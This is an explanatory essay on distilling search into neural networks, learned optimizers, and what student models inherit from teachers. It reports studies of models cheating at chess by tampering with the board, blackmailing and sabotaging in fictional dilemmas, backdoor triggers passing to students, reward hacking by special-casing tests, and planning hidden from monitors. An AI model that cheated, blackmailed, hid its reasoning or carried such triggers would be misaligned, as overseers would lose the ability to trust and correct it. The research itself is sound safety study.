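The network finished 412 Elo points behind its teacher, Stockfish, a gap at which the weaker player is expected to score about 9%. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, which memorization can't explain because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data. Stockfish solved 99.8%, failing on about 20 puzzles compared with about 460 for the network. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach".

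The same network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and people tend to resign lost games that programs play on. A chess master who looked at the games also noticed occasional tactical mistakes by the network, which programs may punish more severely than people do. If so, the network's strength depends on whether its opponent can find the positions that the network handles badly.

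Some of the network's weaknesses came from its training data, which gave every forced win Stockfish found the same value, 100%, whether it took three moves or ten. In completely won positions, the network therefore rated several moves as equally good, switched between plans, and sometimes drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the network's results include a little help from search.

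Better network designs have narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. On a scale that puts the network from 2024 at 2,299, it scored 2,374 from a single evaluation of the board and 2,466 when it rated every legal move. An older Leela network of about the same size scored 2,096 and 2,168. In early tests, Monroe and colleagues found that students were almost equally strong whichever kind of network had guided the teacher's search, and concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than the kind of network it uses. The better network also made the full Leela engine more than 100 points stronger, so the teacher improved too.

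*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another Leela network as playing at grandmaster level without search. The network won all five games in the paper's own match, but this is only weak support because its one opponent was rated above 2,100, well below a grandmaster.

### What a search is worth in training

More training can make up for less search. Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* by training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards of different sizes and testing the networks for the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much computation during play. This held even down to a search of a single position, in which the network plays the move it rates highest. At that rate, a network with about 200 times as much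 training could play as well without search as the original network does with a 512-position search.

Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training for the same improvement, since a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. But training happens once and improves play in every later game. The trade-off between training and search may be less favourable in harder games. Jones's best networks already matched perfect play on a 9×9 board, so search could not improve their play any further.

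Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. Christiano pointed out that the same figure holds for a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. This is best-of-n sampling, and for n = 2 the limit of n/(n + 1) is also two thirds. Jones thought the agreement between the two games might be a coincidence.

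*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) studies a similar tradeoff for language models, dividing a fixed amount of computation between training a model and drawing repeated answers from it. Under this shared budget, the best choice is to train on far more text for the model's size than standard formulas recommend.

A language model can use extra computation by making more attempts or reasoning longer in each one, and distillation can reduce the need for either. Before the theorem prover OptProver was trained with expert iteration, making its smallest search budget 32 times larger raised its success rate. Two rounds of expert iteration achieved about four fifths of that gain on the smallest budget.

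Reasoning models learn in a similar way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes them as searching over possible chains of thought, with reinforcement learning distilling the successful chains back into the model. This makes failed attempts rarer, but the model still writes out its reasoning. Moving that reasoning into the network is a further step. Deep Cogito's shorter reasoning chains are a partial example, but the company compared them with those of DeepSeek R1, which was not its model's teacher, so the comparison doesn't show what share of a teacher's power the shorter chains kept.

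### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, argues that a search and a distilled network differ in kind. A *direct* optimizer works out a fresh solution to each problem. If L(y) is the loss from choosing y, it computes

g(x) = argmin over y of L(y)

An *amortized* optimizer learns from many solved examples (x, y) and then applies what it has learned. A commenter on Millidge's post wrote this as

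g(x) = f(x; φ), where φ = argmin of the average of L( y, f(x; φ) ) over the examples

In the second case, all the optimization happens during training. When a new problem arrives, the network just evaluates f, and the computation used in training is spread, or amortized, over every later use. AlphaGo Zero combines the two kinds of optimization, since its direct search relies on an amortized network.

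Millidge thinks this difference matters for safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can arrive at behaviour completely unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer should stay close to its training data, because more computation only makes it better at modelling that data. If the data contain few harmful solutions, a better model should be safer. The same property limits what the model can do. If someone asks a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem, the most accurate continuation is what people today would guess such a book contains.

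One commenter objected that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution, so the description doesn't make a system harmless. Another noted that people can build a direct optimizer around an amortized one, as they already do with programs that call a language model repeatedly. Millidge acknowledges that a trained network might also contain a direct optimizer.

The most important objection for expert iteration comes from a commenter who argued that in reinforcement learning, extra computation goes mainly into generating new experience. If this experience includes the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, the amortized model will learn them too, and removing them from the data may be as hard as keeping the search away from them. In expert iteration, a direct optimizer produces new data in every round, so the network may stay close to its latest training data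 while the data move further from where the loop began. Five rounds of best-of-16 selection can move a model by 20 bits even if no single round takes it outside that round's training data.

The two kinds of optimizer may also exploit a flawed score differently. Another commenter cited research on over-optimization in which the results followed different curves depending on whether a system selected answers for each question separately or trained a model by reinforcement learning. So a test of how much selection a proxy can withstand in a search may not apply to a model trained on the same proxy.

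Millidge's claim about staying near the data is also hard to turn into a prediction about situations unlike the training data. Millidge expected errors in new situations to shrink predictably as networks grow. A commenter doubted this, because the known scaling laws describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the ways a new situation might differ.

### Where the network falls short

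Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles for which an intermediate layer of a Leela network had the right move but the final output did not. In 87% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, which means giving up material for something more valuable. In 68%, the network preferred a quiet move.

They then ran the search that Leela uses in training on the same puzzles. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move and ranked that move first in 99.4% of cases. If these positions had come up during training, the network would have had the right target. They almost certainly never did, so the network applied a bias toward safe play that works well in most games.

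The optimization power missing from the policy was still available elsewhere in the program. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy selected. The full engine also solved the puzzles when it had enough time to search. But this took more searching because the search starts with the moves the policy rates highest, and the policy rated other moves above the correct one.

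These puzzles come from a sample of the network's failures, so they don't measure how often it fails. The tournaments and larger puzzle sets are better evidence of that. A network can match a fixed and fairly weak search, as in Hex. In chess, a network solves most of the puzzles a strong engine solves but remains several hundred rating points weaker. The loss is greatest in rare positions where the move that usually works is wrong. Iterated amplification would keep producing inputs of this kind, because H sends the copies subquestions that may be unlike anything in their training data. The amplified system can answer such a question by breaking it up further, but the distilled model has to rely on whatever usually worked before.

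## Whether the distilled model searches internally

A chess network that plays without a search program could still be looking ahead inside its layers. If it has only stored its teacher's responses, it should perform worse on inputs unlike its training data. A network that had learned to search could work out answers for unfamiliar inputs, but it would need a standard for ranking the options, and that standard could be wrong.

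Suppose H asks a distilled assistant to organize a conference in a country where it has never booked anything. An assistant with only stored responses will probably do the job badly, and H will notice. One that searches for plans may do it well, but if it ranks them by satisfaction ratings, it will be just as good at finding ways to inflate those ratings.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on how the system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

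A trained network that meets the definition is a *learned optimizer*, or "mesa-optimizer". Programmers choose the loss that training minimizes, but the network's own objective is whatever training happened to find that gave good results. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

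Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training would produce such a network. Suppose training can spend P bits of optimization power on a task with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization by itself costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over all the situations. The power available in each situation is then

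( P − f(x) ) / N + x

Suppose, for example, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 1, so internal search supplies only one of about 50 bits. Raising the number of situations to 200 makes x = 10 the best choice, and internal search then supplies all ten bits, twice what training could provide without it. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable assumptions, but it shows why varied tasks should favour learned search.

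A preference for compact networks also favors internal search, since one procedure for solving mazes takes less space than a list of turns for every maze. Pressure to answer quickly favors stored shortcuts instead, because they are faster than searching. Distillation therefore creates pressure both for and against internal search, because it trains a network to match the results of a search in far less time. Hubinger and colleagues add that time pressure could make any learned optimizer that arises more likely to pursue a proxy, since proxies are often faster to compute than the real objective.

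Iterated amplification may also push the model toward internal search, because it trains the model to predict a person's decisions. People often choose by weighing options against their goals, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reproduce this reasoning could use the same process to choose its own outputs.

### Selecting and steering

You can't tell from a network's strength whether it searches. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes choosing among options from steering towards a result. A heat-seeking missile steers by turning towards more heat until it hits the target, without ever comparing possible destinations. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay on the same distinction, gives an example of selection in which someone finds the target with a device that can teleport to any point in space and back.

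A chess network could work like the missile and win by improving its position a little on every move, without representing any later move. Demski points out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition correctly excludes bottle caps but also excludes far more powerful steering systems. A network with no internal search could therefore still steer the world strongly towards a bad outcome.

To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to look inside it. They often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some fact, such as a future move, from the network's internal values, or *activations*. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why this isn't enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its later numbers, even though writing them requires no planning. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing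 the activations and checking whether the output changes to match.

Even if a plan causes the model's output, the model may not have found that plan by searching. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A search generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

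### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the closest test case for distillation, because its network learned from search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies a 15-layer version trained by supervised learning on tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what it stores about each one.

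Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers changed a detail of the position, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original board.

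When they did this for the square of White's second move, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The researchers also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting the number for this link to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of the second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

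These tests followed one line of play and didn't examine whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it weighs the consequences of both. Cruz also traced the look-ahead to the player's fourth move, the seventh counting both sides, although the signal there was weak. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The component in layer 12 responded to certain arrangements of squares at any depth, which could be a general method of looking ahead or very flexible pattern matching.

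Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that the network solves in an intermediate layer and then gets wrong. The look-ahead still worked, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. To counter the network's bias towards safe play, they shifted the activations in a late layer to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. An internal search therefore helps with new situations only if its result affects the output.

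### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The main networks in these studies learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for every step, so they had no search to imitate. The same three layers run three times before each step and pass their activations on to the next step, which gives the networks a kind of memory.

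Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that the activations for each square encode the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. These directions form routes across the board. To test whether the routes control behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They then added the pattern that encodes "never", rather than a direction, to squares on the short route and marked the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of the same size, the figures were 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%.

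The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move. In harder levels, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could read at least 90% of the box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they changed the encoded direction of a box, the agent's next action changed to match in 49% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any of them, the rate was 82.5%.

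The same team noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about 75% of the early circles disappeared when the agent had to wait six steps first. The agent had apparently learned to accept a lower reward in exchange for extra computation. The team still concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search, because they couldn't find a value attached to each plan.

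Several of the same researchers reached a different conclusion after examining the weights more closely. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels (sets of activations covering the whole board) store the routes. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The weights between the channels extend each route square by square. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along it and erases the dead end. When two routes for a box conflict, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other, and cutting the connections between them leaves both active.

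Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that the agent is a learned optimizer and that the strength of its activations serves as its estimate of value. It comes closer to being a learned optimizer than the other networks here, but it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition only if "explicitly represented" is read loosely. The training reward favours short routes, yet the activations don't record a route's length. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its choices therefore match the reward on ordinary levels but not on specially arranged ones. This difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is the same kind of mismatch as when an agent seeks red things instead of doors.

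These agents learned to plan without being trained to imitate a search, so Leela's look-ahead may not come from its search targets either. Settling this would require training the same network with and without those targets.

### Planning ahead in language models

The language models tested to date plan less far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". An internal feature representing "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the word. Changing this feature altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, so the plan covered most of a line.

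Hanna and Ameisen count a representation of a later word as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the preceding text to fit. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already represent "accountant" in some form. Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These results show that the planned word affects the choice of article, but the planning reaches only one word ahead.

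On rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often represented the rhyme in advance, but they didn't build the line toward it. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on both rhymes and question answering, and mechanisms similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such results depend on the test. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping in activations from a poem with a different rhyme redirects the output. A model can have the first kind of place without the second.

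All these models were first trained to predict text, rather than to match the results of a search. They are also small or old by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of today's largest models. Planning a word in advance is also much less than searching, and Hanna and Ameisen's tests don't show a model composing several second lines and choosing the best by some score.

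### How much search fits in a network

Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives a reason to expect little search inside distilled models. A search has to repeat steps and follow branches, but a standard network passes its input through a fixed number of layers with no loops. Millidge therefore thinks powerful learned optimizers would be hard to fit into current networks, though larger or better designs might change this.

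The evidence fits this argument fairly well. Leela's network has 15 layers, and its look-ahead fades at about seven moves. The Sokoban agent reuses its layers and carries results forward from earlier steps, and its plans extend about 50 steps. However, a fixed number of layers limits only how many steps can depend on one another, not how much a network can compute in parallel, and the Sokoban agent extends many routes at once. Reusing layers doesn't remove every limit either. On simple zigzag levels larger than those used in training, an adapted version of the agent succeeded up to 15×15 squares and failed from 16×16 on, however long it waited. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 later allowed the agent to solve a 40×40 level.

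Written reasoning can supply the missing steps. A language model runs all its layers again for every token it writes, and each pass can use the earlier tokens. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has 1,000 passes to propose an option, find a flaw and try another. Millidge also raises this possibility and describes step-by-step prompting as drawing out a basic form of planning. People can read such a search, at least in part, although Millidge warns that a model might hide information in its wording for later passes to use.

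If distillation trains a model to give the same answers without the written reasoning, the model loses those extra passes. It may then replace the search with shortcuts, which would make it weaker on unfamiliar problems. Or it may do some of the planning within its layers, where an overseer can't read it. Hanna and Ameisen study unwritten planning partly because it could allow a model to scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text.

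### What the search would be for

None of these experiments shows what objective an internal search would serve outside the network's training task. The chess studies show that later moves affect the choice of the first, but they don't show why the network ranks one line above another. The larger Sokoban levels have the same boxes and targets, so they don't test a different task. The features that Hanna and Ameisen found in language models seem to represent the planned word in any context, so they don't indicate why a model would choose it.

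More training on the same task might not determine which goal the model learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent in a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can, so training that judges only their actions can't favour one over the other. Distillation has the same limit because it judges a model only by its answers.

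One could tell the two agents apart by disconnecting the lamp. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues ran a similar test by building a level in which the shorter route was not the first to connect. They knew to separate these two properties because they had already worked out how the agent chose its routes. To design such a test for an assistant trained on H's answers, someone would first have to guess which other aims could have produced the same answers.

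## Experiments on what a student model takes over from its teacher

In some experiments, researchers give a teacher model a known property, so they don't have to guess at hidden ones, then train a student on the teacher's output and test the student for that property. Other experiments measure a property developers already care about, such as refusing harmful requests, before and after distillation. None of the experiments described here involves many rounds of amplification with people taking part. Most test whether a single distillation preserves alignment, so they provide much less evidence about a long series of rounds.

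### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, and called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked about its favourite animal, a student trained this way may answer that it likes cats best.

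A person checking the training data would find only numbers. A short calculation shows how they can still carry the trait if both models start from the same weights θ. Suppose training has moved the teacher to θ + d, where d is small, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by

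m = η · JᵀJd

where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

d · m = η · ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student's first step can't lead away from the teacher, and it leads towards the teacher if their outputs differ at all. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. The argument fails if the two models start far apart, because d is then no longer small, and in their experiments traits did not pass between different base models.

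Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices whose shared width r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. A low rank allows only simple changes. The love of cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8, and a love of eagles at rank 64. Both effects weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when training could adjust all the weights.

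The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, students trained under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Under that same prompt, 97.9% of their answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite animal, compared with 0.9% when the prompt called the model Qwen. Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on traits, but it also means an audit under the wrong prompt would miss the trait.

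Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model available in versions with different starting weights and orders of training data. They trained students under many settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

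| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither architecture nor model family | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start therefore isn't strictly necessary, at least in models this small, but the trait passes far more weakly without one.

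Nobody has fully explained what in the numbers carries the trait. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network, which turns its bias into a pattern that only a very similar network can turn back. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, which means that much of the signal was in those frequencies. In another family of models, only 5% to 36% remained.

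Testing a teacher doesn't reliably predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to prefer bears using documents that stated the preference at the end, and others using documents that stated it at the start. The two groups were about equally biased, but the second group passed on much less of the bias.

### Abilities, backdoors and cheating

Preferring cats is very different from having a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also points out that the animal experiments can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or just a tendency to think of the animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore tested properties that are harder to mistake for something else.

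The researchers' most artificial test used a small neural network with random weights that turns four integers into four others. No model could have encountered this function before, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then extended lists of words and answered everyday requests. From this text, the researchers removed all digits and every word that appeared in the task's instructions. They scored the student by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that its predictions explain.

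| Property | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (R²) | Word lists and everyday answers | 0.27 for a simple linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | Everyday answers | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | 0% for men's names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
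| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

In the chess test, the model faces an engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained only on numbers from the cheating teacher won 43.2% of their games this way. Training on numbers from ordinary teachers, or from teachers with a random change to their activations, did not increase cheating. Each student played only 64 games, but all three of the cheating teacher's students cheated in at least half of them.

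The students took over about half of the teacher's advantage at counting letters, about half of its extra cheating, and a quarter of its habit of switching to French. These results show that abilities and faults can both transfer through data that contains no examples of either. The shares come from different models and training methods, so they don't show which transfers more easily.

Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the one token it wrote. When trained on written text alone, the student learned to answer the random-network task with four integers, but its predictions were useless. The habit of switching to French did pass through written numbers, but this took 50 times as many sequences, and the rate never rose above 17%. Developers often distil on probabilities, so that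 part of the method is realistic. But in most of the tests, Dubiński and colleagues also trained only certain layers, which strengthened the effect and isn't standard practice. They describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, and don't know how much of it occurs in commercial training.

Changing the base model blocked the transfer. A model from a different family, trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training. The transfer is strong when the teacher and student start from the same model, which could easily happen in iterated amplification, since the cheapest way to get the next model is to continue training the current one.

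A hidden trait can also pass to a student through reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student trained only on its own answers and one score per answer from a judge with a hidden trait, and it still acquired the trait. The part of the score that reflected the trait was ten to a hundred times smaller than the rest. In iterated amplification, this corresponds to distilling by approval instead of imitation. A trait that the copies share could reach the next model even though they wrote none of its training text.

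A student can also take over a hidden fault from its teacher while improving in other ways. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues with a teacher that behaved harmfully whenever a prompt contained a trigger. The student learned to do the same, but it also became better at refusing ordinary harmful requests. On a safety test without the trigger, it would have looked safer than before distillation. The attack required someone to plant the trigger in both the teacher and the training prompts, so it isn't evidence that such faults appear by accident.

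### Properties that stay behind

Some properties don't pass from teacher to student. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to remove unwanted abilities. *Unlearning* means training a model until it no longer shows an ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. The ability came back even when Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information.

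They then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned model. The student learned the behaviour they wanted but not the suppressed ability. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so they also developed UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains the copy to match the original's outputs. This too made unlearning harder to reverse, including on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

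The result fits with subliminal learning. A student that starts from its teacher's weights can take over traits that a reader would never see in the teacher's outputs, whereas one that starts from scratch has to learn everything from those outputs. Starting from scratch would therefore help a developer get rid of a teacher's hidden faults, but it could also lose a good property that seldom affects the teacher's answers, such as a readiness to accept correction in a situation that never came up during training.

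Safety training is one thing a student can miss. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 for safety using 106,000 labelled prompts, then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented no safety training for these smaller models, so anything they learned about safety from R1 had to come through the samples.

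Comparisons of models before and after this distillation give mixed results. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested five models with an attack that adds text to the end of a harmful request. Two of the Qwen models became more resistant and two others changed little. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the attack's success rate rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Distillation may have overwritten the safety training this model already had, so the rise doesn't show how much of R1's safety training the student took over.

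The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation on risky questions in Chinese. The models refused 26–33% of the questions before distillation and 20–28% afterwards, but their rates of harmful answers mostly fell too, from 0–17.8% to 0–7.6%. Refusal rates alone would have suggested that distillation made the models less safe.

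A newer experiment suggests that measuring safety straight after distillation isn't enough. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared ways of passing safety to SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One teacher had learned to be safe during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Another had learned this only afterwards. The students trained either on fixed data or *on-policy*, meaning that the teacher supervised text the student had written. At first, all the students looked safe, with average attack success rates of at most 2.58%.

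Further fine-tuning then raised the attack success rate from 1.78% to 15.82% for the student whose teacher had learned safety late, and from 0.31% to 15.47% for the student that hadn't trained on-policy. The student with both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy supervision held up better. Two students can thus be almost equally safe when distillation ends and differ greatly after more training. In iterated amplification, more training always follows, because every distilled model is the starting point for the next round. However, these models were small, and the test covers only resistance to attacks, which is much narrower than alignment.

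Training a student model on its teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three small models became more likely to give harmful answers to jailbreak prompts after they trained on a teacher's safe responses. When the training data contained only simple refusals, two of the three became safer, so the choice of examples explains much of the loss of safety. All three got worse at mathematics, whichever data they were trained on.

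### Training on cases and training on reasons

If a student learns only what its training answers contain, improving those answers should improve the student. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that attacks succeeded much less often against four models when they were trained on safety reasoning the teacher wrote under redesigned prompts than when they were trained on its usual reasoning. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same question at Anthropic.

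In fictional dilemmas where Claude could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The first attempt to reduce this rate was to train the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, in all of which the AI had behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%.

They then regenerated the examples with an extra instruction, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The actions in the examples were as good as before, but the answers gave more of the ethical reasoning behind them. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

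A very different set of examples, in which a person faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, did equally well with a twenty-eighth of that larger amount. The model trained on these examples also did best on a separate automated audit, where training directly on dilemmas like the test had not reduced misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

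The advice came from a process that resembles an amplified system. Several calls to Claude wrote a dilemma, improved it and drafted an answer. A final call compared the whole conversation with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. When the training answers were made without that final call, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. This is good evidence that a model can learn a standard from the outputs of a slower process that applies it. But the experiment covered only one round and, as in Constitutional AI, no person checked whether Claude had misread the standard.

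Explaining the standard directly also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The largest mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, which suggests that they hadn't fully taken on the character that the documents describe.

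Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less positive about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The weak results from training on cases agree with this, but the advice data are an exception, as far as the audit could measure.

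### Faults that the training creates

Removing an instruction before training can also do harm, as *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) showed. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, but a program can cheat and pass it by treating that test's input as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and 28% of its answers special-cased the wrong test.

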